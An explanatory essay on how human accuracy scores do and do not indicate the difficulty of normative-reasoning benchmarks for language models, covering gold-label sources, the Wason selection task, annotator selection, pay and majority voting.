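# Using human accuracy to judge how hard a normative-reasoning benchmark is

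## What is compared, and why benchmark authors report a human score

Normative reasoning is working out what a person must, may or must not do in a given case, or what would be appropriate, under moral, social, legal or stated rules. Researchers test language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on it by giving them hundreds or thousands of short cases and checking their answers against a key. They often give the same cases to people and report the human score beside the models' scores. The human score can measure how hard the task is, and readers tend to treat it that way, but it does so only under conditions that authors do not always meet or report. Many authors collected the score for a different purpose.

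### From one item to a score

Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) introduce *Where Norms and References Collide* with a request for a mug. In a variant of their example, Dana is making tea for a visitor in an office kitchen and says to a robot, "Pass me the mug." There are three mugs on the counter. Mug A is clean, and mugs B and C have old coffee in them. The words alone don't settle which mug Dana means, but the norm is to serve drinks in clean cups, so Dana means A.

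This question, with its three possible answers, is an item. The answer that the benchmark's authors count as correct, here A, is the item's gold label. It may come from their own judgment, a written rule or a vote among people, and the source matters a good deal. A benchmark is a set of items together with a way of scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, adds that the task and the scoring rule together stand for some phenomenon of interest. For the mug items, that would be something like a grasp of everyday manners, and the items are only a sample of the endless situations in which someone could show it. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that there is no general way to prove that a particular benchmark faithfully measures the skill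 behind it.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the answer matches the gold label. If a model's answers match the labels on 60 of 100 mug items, its accuracy is 60%. This calculation does not depend on the labels being right. If the gold label were mistakenly B, a model that picked the clean mug would lose the point.

Chance level is the accuracy that blind guessing would produce, which is one in three for the mug. It varies a lot between benchmarks. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten sets of questions about images, with the number of options ranging from two to five, so chance ranged from 50% down to 20%. A guesser who knows which answer is most common can do better than chance. If the clean mug is the right answer in 70 of the 100 items, a program that always picks it scores 70% without any understanding of the norm.

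Published benchmarks of normative reasoning have much the same form as the mug item, though their questions differ widely. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a model reads a Reddit post about a personal conflict and decides whether the writer, the other party, both or neither is at fault, or whether the post leaves out too much to judge. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), it marks which of five moral concerns a text expresses: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. In *ScopeBench*, by Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), it decides whether a norm binds everyone, like the ban on torture, or only a particular community, like the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), it chooses which rule of an online community a case breaks, or answers "No rules broken".

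### What a model's score leaves open

Suppose a model scores 60% on the hundred mug items, with the three mugs correct about equally often. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model is probably using some relevant information. We can conclude little else from the score alone. Any attentive adult might score 98%, in which case the model is poor at manners, or the scenes might be so sketchy that nobody could do much better than 60%.

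The mix of items can also make a score misleading. Of the 3,323 norms that Liang and colleagues collected, 2,348 are local, so a program that answers "local" every time would score about 71%. GPT-4.1, one of the models they tested, scored 77% overall but misclassified 70% of the universal norms.

The usual way to put a model's score into perspective is to compare it with a human baseline, the score that people get on the benchmark's items. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of benchmarks, includes a human baseline as a criterion for this reason, and gives full marks only to authors who also explain how they obtained it. Many authors report no human baseline. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with one in 32.4% of the benchmark articles they reviewed, and Kang and colleagues found that 52 of 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images had none.

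### Three uses of a human score

Some authors report a human score to show that the task can be done at all. This requires only a few people to succeed, and it matters little how many others fail. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, is a clear example, though it is not about norms. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that met a threshold for being easy for humans.

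Other authors want a target that models should reach or pass, so it matters a great deal which people set it. IBM's Deep Blue had a definite opponent at chess, Garry Kasparov, but Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, complain that language researchers often estimate their human baseline vaguely and then treat it as an established level that systems simply need to beat. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the system, and then computing the percentage of them that the system outperforms. This could show that a model outperforms the median person but still falls well short of the best.

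The remaining use of human accuracy is to measure difficulty, with lower accuracy taken to mean a harder task. This requires the success rate of a stated group of people, working under stated conditions, on items that nobody selected for being easy, rather than the best performer's score or proof that somebody succeeded.

One set of answers can give a different figure for each purpose. Suppose five people answer a long series of items, each gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. At least one of them is right on 99.8% of the items, so nearly every item is doable. At least three are right on about 84%, which becomes the target if the author uses a majority vote. The typical person's score is 70%. Whether a model that scores 77% is above or below human level therefore depends on which figure the author reports.

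The purpose of a human score also affects how a benchmark is designed. An author who wants to show that the task is doable has every reason to remove items that people fail. This is harmless if the score is only a target, but it ruins the score as a measure of difficulty, because the score then reflects the filter as well as the task. Human scores differ widely on V\*, a benchmark that involves finding small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in the study by Kang and colleagues reached at most 60.6% on a sample of its items, using a fixed-size screen and choosing between only two options. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ in several ways. Kang and colleagues say the published score was meant only to show that people could solve the task, and they do not accuse anyone of error. They conclude that a human score without its protocol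 cannot support specific claims about difficulty.

### Difficulty for people, difficulty for models, and disagreement

An item is hard for people, or for models, if it has a settled answer and many of them miss it. The two kinds of difficulty go together to some extent. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Yet the strongest model discussed there, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used many models' answers to estimate how hard questions were, and found that on most datasets these estimates had little or no positive correlation with human-based measures of difficulty.

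Different things can also make questions hard for people and for models. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Japanese quizzes and found that they struggled more than people did when the answer had no Wikipedia entry. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, whereas models scored near chance at every level on topics unfamiliar to them.

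Cognitive scientists commonly assume that people reason more easily about obligations and permissions than about knowledge and belief. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on both and found no consistent advantage for obligations and permissions. Even the best models often made mistakes when inferring "you may" from "you must". Models may therefore struggle with a task that people find natural, and human accuracy alone would not show this.

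People can disagree about an answer without finding the question hard. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would probably say no, while some pedants and regulators have argued for yes, and neither group finds the question difficult. Conversely, most readers may misapply a leave policy with three nested exceptions, even though they all accept the correct answer once someone explains it.

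*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) classifies the sources of such trouble, and its categories also apply to the mug example. An annotator, meaning a person who labels items, may make a plain error, such as missing the word "clean". The instructions may leave unclear whether to name the mug Dana has in mind or the one it would be polite to hand over. The scene may omit whether Dana is making tea or washing up, in which case no instructions will help. The answer may depend on the annotator's own values, such as whether they think it is acceptable to borrow a colleague's mug. Or the annotator may not belong to the population whose judgment the authors wanted.

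People also disagree when a question is hard and some of them get it wrong, so disagreement among annotators does not by itself prove that an item lacks a right answer. *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026) lists real difficulty among the causes of disagreement, along with an underspecified labelling scheme and competing readings that are each defensible.

### Four outcomes and their usual readings

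The human and model scores tend to fall into one of four patterns. In the first, people score high and models score low, which is usually taken to mean that models lack an ability people have. A normative example is *EgoNormia* (2025), which asks what one should do in situations filmed from a first-person view. People scored 92.4% and models 53.7%. People would be very unlikely to score that high if the labels were mostly arbitrary or wrong, so the models' low score probably has another cause, such as weak reasoning about norms or trouble with the video.

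High scores from both people and models are usually taken to mean that the task is easy and the benchmark has served its purpose. On one part of SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language-understanding tests, Declerck and colleagues list 100% for people and 99.4% for the best system. But high scores can partly result from how the test items were selected. Six of the models that Liang and colleagues tested reached 97% or 98% at telling universal from local norms, but the researchers had first discarded the 23.5% of candidate norms on which fewer than two of three annotators confirmed the proposed label.

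Predicting what most people will say is not quite the same task as saying what one thinks oneself, and Bowman and Dahl warn that a model can gain an advantage from this difference. This complicates the inference that a model scoring above people has mastered the skill, or is even superhuman at it. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey, reports a milder version of that inference, that beating the human score seems to suggest a system has the skills and knowledge the benchmark requires. The difference between the tasks matters for *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), in which GPT-4.5 predicted the average human judgment of how appropriate 555 everyday behaviours were, and came closer to that average than every participant did.

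In the last case, people and models both score modestly, as they do on SNIC, the benchmark that the mug request comes from. Authors usually conclude that the task is hard for everyone. On its own, this pattern is the least informative of the four, because neither score is high enough to be good evidence that the labels are correct. Three versions of the hundred mug items, all with a human accuracy of 60%, show how much this pattern leaves uncertain.

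People could average 60% on a 100-item benchmark for three different reasons. First, the task may be hard. The labels are right, but each scene runs to a page and people miss the decisive detail 40% of the time, so a better reader could score 100%. Second, the scenes may leave out necessary information, such as whether Dana is making tea or washing up. If 60% of people choose the clean mug on every item, the rest choose a dirty one, and the authors use the most common answer as the gold label, the average person scores 60% without making a mistake. A model that always gives the popular answer would score 100%. Third, some labels may be wrong. If everyone picks the correct mug every time but the authors mislabeled 40 items, a flawless reasoner scores 60%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing the authors' errors.

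A model that also scores 60% has a real weakness in the first version, may be answering just as an ordinary person would in the second, and may be perfect in the third. Accuracy cannot distinguish these situations because it compares each answer with the label, not people's answers with one another. People would agree completely in the mislabelled version but split on every item in the version with the missing detail about tea, however carefully they read.

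## Settling what counts as a correct answer

Calling 40 of the mug labels wrong, as in the last of those versions, requires a standard other than the labels themselves. That standard may be a rule from which the answer follows, the judgment of some group of people, or a ruling by the benchmark's authors or by experts they trust. Authors compute human accuracy the same way in each case, but what it measures depends on the standard, because the standard determines what it means to miss a label.

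### Where a gold label comes from

Suppose a notice in Dana's office kitchen reads "Serve visitors in clean mugs", and the item states that the tea is for a visitor and that only mug A is clean. The correct answer, mug A, follows from the rule and the facts. A person who picks mug B has overlooked something or reasoned badly, and would presumably admit it if a colleague went through the steps. Human accuracy here measures how often people derive the answer correctly. It can be very low without casting doubt on the labels, because they don't depend on people's answers.

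If the notice were taken down and 100 office workers were asked which mug Dana means, 70 might choose A, and an author may make A the gold label because of that vote. The other 30 disagree with the majority but have not clearly made a mistake. With such a label, human accuracy measures how closely a typical person agrees with the group. Authors often use a plurality label, the answer that more annotators chose than any other, even if fewer than half chose it. SNIC uses plurality labels, as does Scruples, a set of Reddit anecdotes in which community members voted on who was in the wrong.

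An author can also decide the answers alone or leave them to an expert, but then a miss may be either an error or a disagreement. Suppose a lawyer labels cases by whether a landlord gave "reasonable notice". One person misses a label because she doesn't know that a statute sets a minimum of 28 days, which is an error. Another misses a label in a case where no statute sets a minimum, because he thinks two weeks was enough and the lawyer doesn't. That is a disagreement, and other lawyers might side with him. The human score counts both misses the same way. The author could try to tell them apart by writing down a reason for each label and showing it to the people who missed it. Those who then withdraw their answer probably made an error, although some people will defer to any lawyer.

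Real labels often have more than one source. For example, a notice on the wall may require people to leave mugs clean, but somebody still has to decide whether a rinsed mug counts as clean.

### Describing judgments and prescribing answers

The vote of the 100 office workers supports a descriptive label, which reports what people judge. A prescriptive label states what is right or what someone ought to do. Even when the two labels have the same wording, they need different evidence. A bigger survey could show that the descriptive label was wrong, for instance because the first 100 workers all came from one untidy firm, but no survey could by itself show that a prescriptive label was wrong, since a majority can be mistaken.

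Suppose most annotators in a town think it is acceptable for landlords to turn away foreigners. The correct descriptive label is then "acceptable", and a resident who answers "unacceptable" is marked wrong, but this does not show that she finds moral reasoning hard.

Confusion arises when a benchmark pairs a prescriptive question with a descriptive answer key. "Who is in the wrong?" invites people to give their own verdict, but the key records the forum's. If the question is instead who most readers of the forum would blame, an answer that doesn't match the key is an error, because there is a fact about what those readers say. However, the item then tests how well people predict opinion, so someone with excellent moral judgment but no sense of how Reddit users judge would do badly.

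Derived labels are prescriptive only in a limited way. We can infer from the kitchen notice that the rule requires mug A, but not that the rule is good.

### Wason's selection task

The selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, is a famous example in psychology of a derived label that most people miss. Cheng and Holyoak (1985) describe a typical version in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7. Participants have to pick exactly the cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

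Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel, so the correct answer is to turn A and 7. The B doesn't need to be turned because the rule applies only to vowels, and the 4 doesn't because the rule allows an even number behind any letter.

Typically fewer than 10% of college students give the correct answer, A and 7, according to Cheng and Holyoak. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, quote early results in which 4% of people chose the equivalent of A and 7, 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose only the A. Tossing a coin for each card would produce the right combination one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, so people do roughly as well as chance. They are not guessing, though, since nearly half of them choose the same wrong answer. An author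 who labelled this item by plurality would make A and 4 the gold label, report a human accuracy of about 46%, and mark the logically correct answer wrong.

People do much better with many deontic rules, which state an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. Suppose the four cards represent four people in a bar, one drinking beer, one drinking ginger ale, one aged 22 and one aged 19. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. The logic is the same as before, and the right answer is to check the beer drinker and the 19-year-old. Richard Griggs and James Cox tested a rule of this kind in 1982, and 75% of people solved it, according to Nautilus.

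Familiarity with bars cannot be the whole explanation. Cheng and Holyoak gave 44 students at the University of Michigan an ordinary card rule and a permission rule with almost no content, that anyone who takes "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". Of the students who saw the permission rule first, 61% solved it, and of those who saw the card rule first, 19% solved it. Cheng and Holyoak propose that people learn general patterns about permission from everyday life, including that a person who has not met the condition must not act. Someone who applies that pattern will check the card that people overlook in the ordinary card problem.

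In another experiment, students in Michigan and Hong Kong had to enforce a rule that sealed letters must carry a 20-cent stamp. Hong Kong had had a similar rule until about six months earlier, and students there did well. The Michigan students did significantly better when they were told that sealed mail counted as personal and therefore cost more. The correct answer was the same throughout. So human accuracy on a derived label depends on the item's wording and people's backgrounds, as well as on the derivation.

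*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments and found that 19% of selections were correct for abstract rules, 29% for everyday rules and 64% for deontic rules. These percentages exclude all answers other than four standard selections, so the true success rates are lower.

### Language models on the same task

In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) turned the selection task into a benchmark of 160 problems. Half have deontic rules, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room". The other half have what they call descriptive rules, which state a regularity rather than a requirement. (This use of "descriptive" is unrelated to descriptive labels.) They scored by exact match, so a model got a point only if it named both correct cards and no others.

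The table gives the accuracy of the nine open-weight models tested, with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column comes from subtracting the reported differences.

| Model | Deontic rules (%) | Descriptive rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
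| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Every model did better on the deontic rules, by 5 to 45 points, and still did better when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. People also do better on deontic rules. But Abe and colleagues did not collect a human baseline on their own items. The human accuracy they cite, under 10%, comes from the classic abstract task, whereas three quarters of their problems contain a negation. The last row of the table is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 4B reasons about as well as a college student.

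The negations also affect what a correct answer shows. People tend to pick the cards that the rule mentions and ignore any "not", which psychologists call matching bias. If the visitor must enter when the lamp is on, the matching cards are "lamp on" and "visitor enters", but "visitor enters" is wrong. If the visitor must *not* enter, both cards are correct. The smaller gpt-oss model chose the second correct card in 55% of the problems with a plain obligation and in 95% of those where the only change was from "must" to "must not". So although an answer that disagrees with a derived label is an error, a correct answer may still come from a shortcut such as matching.

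### Whether the logical answer is the right standard

Oaksford and Chater argue that logic is the wrong standard for the abstract task. In their view, participants are testing a hypothesis, as a scientist would, and the best cards to turn are those expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Their everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. Turning the A corresponds to asking a tripe eater how he feels, turning the 4 to asking a sick person what she has eaten, and turning the 7 to asking a healthy person what he has eaten.

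Suppose one person in ten eats tripe and one in five feels sick. An investigator is evenly torn between two possibilities, that all tripe eaters get sick and that tripe has nothing to do with it. Her uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If the first possibility is true, half of all sick people have eaten tripe, and if the second is true, only a tenth have. So if the sick person has eaten tripe, the odds become five to one in favour of the hypothesis, and if she has not, they become nine to five against it. Averaged over both outcomes, the question removes about 0.15 bits of uncertainty. The same calculation gives 0.61 bits for the tripe eater but only 0.05 for the healthy person, who is unlikely to have eaten tripe in either case. When both properties are rare, then, the popular choice of A and 4 is more informative than A and 7. (These figures use the revised model that Oaksford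 and Chater, in *Optimal data selection*, set out later, without its allowance for exceptions.)

One reply is that the instructions settle which answer is correct. In Wason's original version, as Ragni and colleagues describe it, participants had to find out whether the rule was true of the four cards in front of them. Nothing on the back of the 4 could make the rule false of those cards, so turning it over is unnecessary. A person who treats the cards as a sample from a larger population is answering a different, though perhaps more natural, question.

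Jonathan Evans and David Over attacked the theory itself, calling it incorrect as a standard of rationality. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure meets this concern. Ragni and colleagues set the theory aside because it predicts how the choices of two cards correlate but not how often people make each whole selection. They favour a model in which many people lack insight into the importance of counterexamples, which would make the popular choice an error. According to a critique whose abstract appears in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), the data cannot determine this model's parameters, and the model often fits badly.

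A better fit to the data would show how people choose cards, but it would not settle which choice is correct, because that depends on what the experimenter asked them to find out.

The objection is weaker against benchmarks of normative reasoning than against the abstract task. Oaksford and Chater treat deontic rules as rules to obey, not as hypotheses to test, and for someone enforcing such an obligation, their model selects the same cards as logic does. A benchmark author who asks which people might be breaking the rule can therefore be fairly confident that the logical answer is correct.

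Even so, the author may have to specify whose side the participant is on. If the rule is that passengers with a cholera vaccination may enter the country, an immigration officer looks for people who enter without one, while a passenger looks for vaccinated people who are refused entry. In the studies that Oaksford and Chater review, people chose different cards for such permissions depending on their role. Abe and colleagues read the wording strictly and hold that no card is correct for a permission, since a rule that someone *may* enter neither requires them to enter nor forbids anyone else from entering. They therefore left permissions out of their benchmark, so its scores cover only obligations and prohibitions.

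### When a derived label needs a ruling

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which compares reasoning about obligations with epistemic reasoning (about knowledge and belief), contains a clearer case of authors having to decide which answers count as correct. Most of its labels follow from standard deontic logic, a formal theory of obligation and permission. For example, if you are not permitted to litter, you are obliged not to litter.

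The theory gives odd results for "or", however. Most people would infer from "You may travel to Japan or France" that they may travel to Japan, but standard deontic logic does not support this inference. It does allow someone obliged to post a letter to conclude that they are obliged to post it or burn it, which sounds absurd. The researchers followed intuition in setting the correct answers for both patterns and for a third, related one. By their counts, the three patterns make up about a quarter of the 640 normative problems in this part of the benchmark. Someone who applied standard deontic logic without error would therefore score only about 75%, losing marks where the theory disagrees with the researchers' answers.

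Loose wording can also make a derived label unreliable. In one item, the question is whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". The gold label is yes, because whatever is obligatory is permitted. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered no on the grounds that "can choose" makes the matter optional, and that answer is hard to fault.

These labels make it harder to compare normative and epistemic reasoning. On inferences from a single premise, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 84% on the normative problems and 94% on the epistemic ones. Obligations may be harder for it, but part of the gap may come from the labels, because the epistemic problems include none of the three disputed patterns. On arguments with two premises, where both sets use the same patterns, it scored higher on the normative problems (78%) than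 on the epistemic ones (63%).

### Discarding items on which people disagree

Authors can avoid many disputes over labels by dropping the items that annotators disagree on, as Liang and colleagues did with 23.5% of their candidate norms. This raises the human accuracy measured afterwards.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no items. On 60 clear items, 95% of people would give the same answer, and on 40 disputed items only 60% would. Three annotators label every item by majority vote. New people who take the test score about 78% on average. If the benchmark keeps only the items on which all three annotators agreed, about 51 clear and 11 disputed items remain, and new people score about 88%, even though they are no better at the task. Some of the remaining labels are also unreliable, because on two or three of the 11 disputed items the annotators will have happened to agree on the less popular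 answer.

The filter also changes what the benchmark covers. In this example, the share of disputed items falls from 40% to about 18%. If the items are moral cases, the ones the filter keeps will mostly be cases that hardly anyone argues about, such as stealing from a friend, and the ones it removes will often involve conflicting norms. A high score on the remaining items is then good evidence about widely shared norms but poor evidence about dilemmas.

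Whether it is acceptable to drop items that annotators disagree on depends on where the labels come from. If a label is supposed to record a community's judgment and the community is evenly split, it has no clear judgment to record, so the author can reasonably drop the item and describe the benchmark as a test of shared norms. If the label follows from a stated rule, disagreement among annotators is no reason to doubt it, and the filter may be removing items only because they are hard.

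In the worst case, keeping only the items on which annotators agree selects items they all got wrong. At the rates found in early studies of Wason's abstract task, three independent annotators would all choose A and 4, a wrong answer, about 10% of the time, and would all choose A and 7, the correct answer, less than once in 10,000 times. Nearly every item that passed the filter would be one on which the annotators had made the same mistake. A better check on a derived label is to have a second person work through the derivation. An author who still wants to filter can give the discarded items to the people who supply the human baseline and report their accuracy with and without those items.

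## Choosing the people and combining their answers

If the mug labels follow from the notice on the kitchen wall, any careful adult who can read it can supply the human baseline. If the labels record how people in Dana's office use mugs, her colleagues are the natural people to ask, and a stranger's score would mostly measure how well he guesses their habits. The source of the labels narrows the choice of people, but researchers must still decide how many to test, how to prepare and pay them, and how to combine their answers into one number. Two careful researchers who choose differently can publish human scores more than ten points apart for the same items.

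### Lay people, trained annotators and experts

In the benchmark where a lawyer labels cases by whether a landlord gave "reasonable notice", randomly chosen tenants might agree with 55% of the labels, annotators who have studied a two-page guide with 80%, and other housing lawyers with 95%. The first figure measures how hard the cases are for people who don't know the law, the second how hard they are for people who know the author's conventions, and the third how far the profession agrees with the author. If the author reports only that "humans scored 55%", readers may think the law on notice is unclear, when most of the tenants had never heard of the 28-day minimum.

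Testing non-experts can help show whether a benchmark requires specialist knowledge. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about collections of workplace documents, tested graduate researchers who had no professional certification and had not helped create the items they answered. They scored 82.5% on 40 questions, against 60.0% for the strongest model, which is good evidence that most of the questions do not need specialist knowledge. They then reviewed all 40 questions with the reference reasoning and confirmed every gold label, including those they had missed. This suggests that their misses were errors rather than disagreements, although people who read the reasoning behind an answer are more likely to agree with it.

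It is less obvious who counts as an expert on moral cases than on legal questions such as notice periods, where lawyers clearly know more than tenants. Moral philosophers are the usual candidates. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared them with lay people and six language models of the time.

The study had no gold labels. Each respondent read a case, listed its morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached an overall judgment and said what further information would help. Other people compared two answers to the same case and chose the better one on each of these five counts. In the first experiment, which used 12 cases from published datasets and no philosophers, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any count, and several did better. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases that mixed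 the relevant features with irrelevant details and gave fewer moral cues in their wording. They recruited 22 lay respondents, 12 professional philosophers and 586 judges.

The philosophers did not do significantly better than the lay people on any of the five measures in the new cases. Three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, did significantly worse than the lay people at picking out the relevant features. The difference was moderate. For Claude, which was furthest behind, the fitted statistical model implies that a judge would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 41% of the time.

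These results are weaker evidence against moral expertise than they seem. The judges were members of the public, who may not reward what philosophers value in an answer. The researchers also entered only the best human answer to each case, by their own assessment. Because 22 lay people answered three cases each, the researchers could choose from five or six lay answers per case, but only three from philosophers. If the two groups are equally good, the best of six will tend to beat the best of three. The selection also favored the humans over the models, since each model competed with its first answer. Claude lost to the best of several lay answers and might have beaten a typical one.

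The study still gives no reason to pay for philosophers when a benchmark tests everyday interpersonal dilemmas. It offers little guidance on legal or institutional norms, which the researchers deliberately left out.

### Members of the community and outsiders

Suppose an item asks whether a guest at a family dinner in Chengdu may leave her chopsticks standing in the rice. Residents of the city might match the labels on 95% of items like this one, visitors from Oslo on 55% and a model on 80%. If the benchmark's author tests only the visitors, the model looks superhuman and the task looks hard, though it is hard only for people who have never lived in Chengdu.

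A resident's disagreement with the label also means something different from an outsider's. If a resident rejects the label, either she disagrees with most locals or the label misreports their opinion, and both are useful to know. An outsider who rejects it is probably just unfamiliar with the norm.

Outsiders can be the better choice when the labels follow from a written rule. If a notice in Dana's office defines "clean" as "washed with soap" but everyone there treats a rinsed mug as clean, her colleagues may answer from habit, while a stranger has only the notice to rely on.

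Many benchmarks fall between these cases, because the norms belong to a loosely defined group. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains 1,200 scenarios in which a company's norm conflicts with its business goals. For example, a customer has just broken a new product and is bitterly disappointed, but the warranty excludes damage caused by the customer. The respondent can comply with the norm, deviate from it or pass the decision to a superior. The researchers recruited crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. The people they recruited know what it is like to work under a company's rules. However, a quarter of the scenarios concern finance, and the researchers acknowledge that finance specialists or senior managers might decide differently.

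### How many people and how many items

An average human score is uncertain because other people might have scored differently, and so might the same people on other items. Adding more of either does not make up for having too few of the other.

SimpleBench, a benchmark of everyday reasoning and trick questions, shows the first problem. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that people outperformed every model tested, with a human score of 83.7% against 81.9% for the best model. The human score comes from only nine people. *SimpleBench*, by the research group Epoch AI, calls it provisional and notes that the nine people saw only some of the 213 questions. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 76% to 91%, which is too wide to settle a difference of two points.

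The second problem affects BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions in SuperGLUE. People scored 89.0% on a sample of 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. With sampling error alone, the 95% interval for that score is roughly 81% to 94%. The best system that Declerck and colleagues list scored 92.4% on the whole test set, so its apparent lead over people could be due to which 100 questions they were given.

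An author who can include only a few items might try to make them representative. *AGORA* chose its 40 questions so that each model scored about the same on them as on the full benchmark and the models kept their ranking. Such a sample can still be unusually easy for people, since what is hard for models is often not what is hard for people. *AGORA* therefore goes too far in concluding that its sample cannot favour the human side.

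With a fixed budget, using more people usually means getting fewer answers from each person or fewer answers per item. In *PsycheMME*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had five annotators answer the same 300 of the 1,000 questions, which concern social situations on video, such as what a person needs and when to step in. The annotators' individual scores ranged from 84.3% to 86.7%, no wider a spread than chance would produce among five equally able people. It hardly matters, then, which of the five an author picks, though five annotators from one pool may resemble one another more than they resemble the public. Kawarada and colleagues instead covered every scenario, with seven workers per scenario and 8,400 decisions in all. Having several answers to each scenario also shows how opinion splits on a single item.

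Readers often cannot judge any of this. Kang and colleagues found human baselines in 49 reports on image-question benchmarks, and 28 of those reports did not give the number of participants.

### Pay, practice and attention checks

SuperGLUE, published in 2019, set the target for language models for several years. Declerck and colleagues checked where the human scores for its ten tasks came from and found that they came from very different methods.

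| SuperGLUE task | Items people answered | How authors combined answers | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores | Not given |
| Reading several sentences (MultiRC) | All 166 | Majority vote of four | Not given |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote of five | $17.00 |
| Reading with common sense (ReCoRD) | Not given | Not given | $3.60 |
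| The other six tasks | 100 per task | Majority vote of five | $23.75 |

The audit suggests that low pay may partly explain why people scored 91.7% on ReCoRD while the best system scored 96.4%. This is plausible, since someone paid $3.60 an hour has good reason to hurry, but it can't be established from the table because the tasks differ in much more than pay. Measuring the effect would require offering similar people two different rates for the same items.

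For RTE, people had to label 20 practice examples with at least 65% accuracy to continue. For the six tasks in the last row, only workers who scored at or above the median in practice went on to the main task. The human scores on those six tasks therefore come from roughly the better half of the people who tried, not from people in general.

An accuracy threshold does further harm when the labels record opinion. Suppose 30% of office workers sincerely think a mug with a little cold coffee is fine for a visitor. They will fail a practice round scored against the majority's labels, and the author will exclude them as poor workers, which raises human accuracy by removing people who disagree. Practice can also teach people the author's conventions if they see the correct answers during it. They are then better informed than ordinary readers, though perhaps no better informed than a model whose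 prompt contains worked examples.

Attention checks are safer because they test whether someone is reading, not whether they agree. Kawarada and colleagues included dummy scenarios that told workers which option to select, and excluded everyone who selected another. Kang and colleagues used eight checks and kept participants who failed at most two. Of the 100 people in their main online study, 84 passed all eight. These checks don't detect a lack of knowledge, so a worker who reads a finance scenario carefully but has no idea what a bank would do will still pass.

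Researchers should choose the instructions just as carefully. The GAIN workers read the same instructions as the models, and the only difference was that they answered by clicking a button. Other differences in format and wording can change scores a great deal.

### From many answers to one score

Suppose again that five people are each right 70% of the time, this time on 100 two-way items. Their average score is 70%, but the author can instead score the majority answer on each item. If the five people's errors are independent, all five are right on 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of the items, exactly four on 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%, and exactly three on 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%. The majority is right in all three cases, so it scores 83.7%.

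A vote helps because the other four people usually outvote one person's mistake. The gain grows with the number of voters. If each person is right 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right 78.4% of the time with three people and 87.4% with seven. When individual accuracy is below 50%, voting lowers it further. If five people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

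This reversal explains why shared errors shrink the gain. Suppose each of the five people is right 95% of the time on half the items, and 45% of the time on the other half, which contain a tempting wrong answer. The average individual still scores 70%. The vote raises accuracy from 95% to 99.9% on the easy half and lowers it from 45% to 40.7% on the misleading half. These effects almost cancel, so the majority scores 70.3%. The errors coincide because the same items mislead everyone, even though nobody has copied anyone else. If all five people miss exactly the same items, the vote doesn't change the score.

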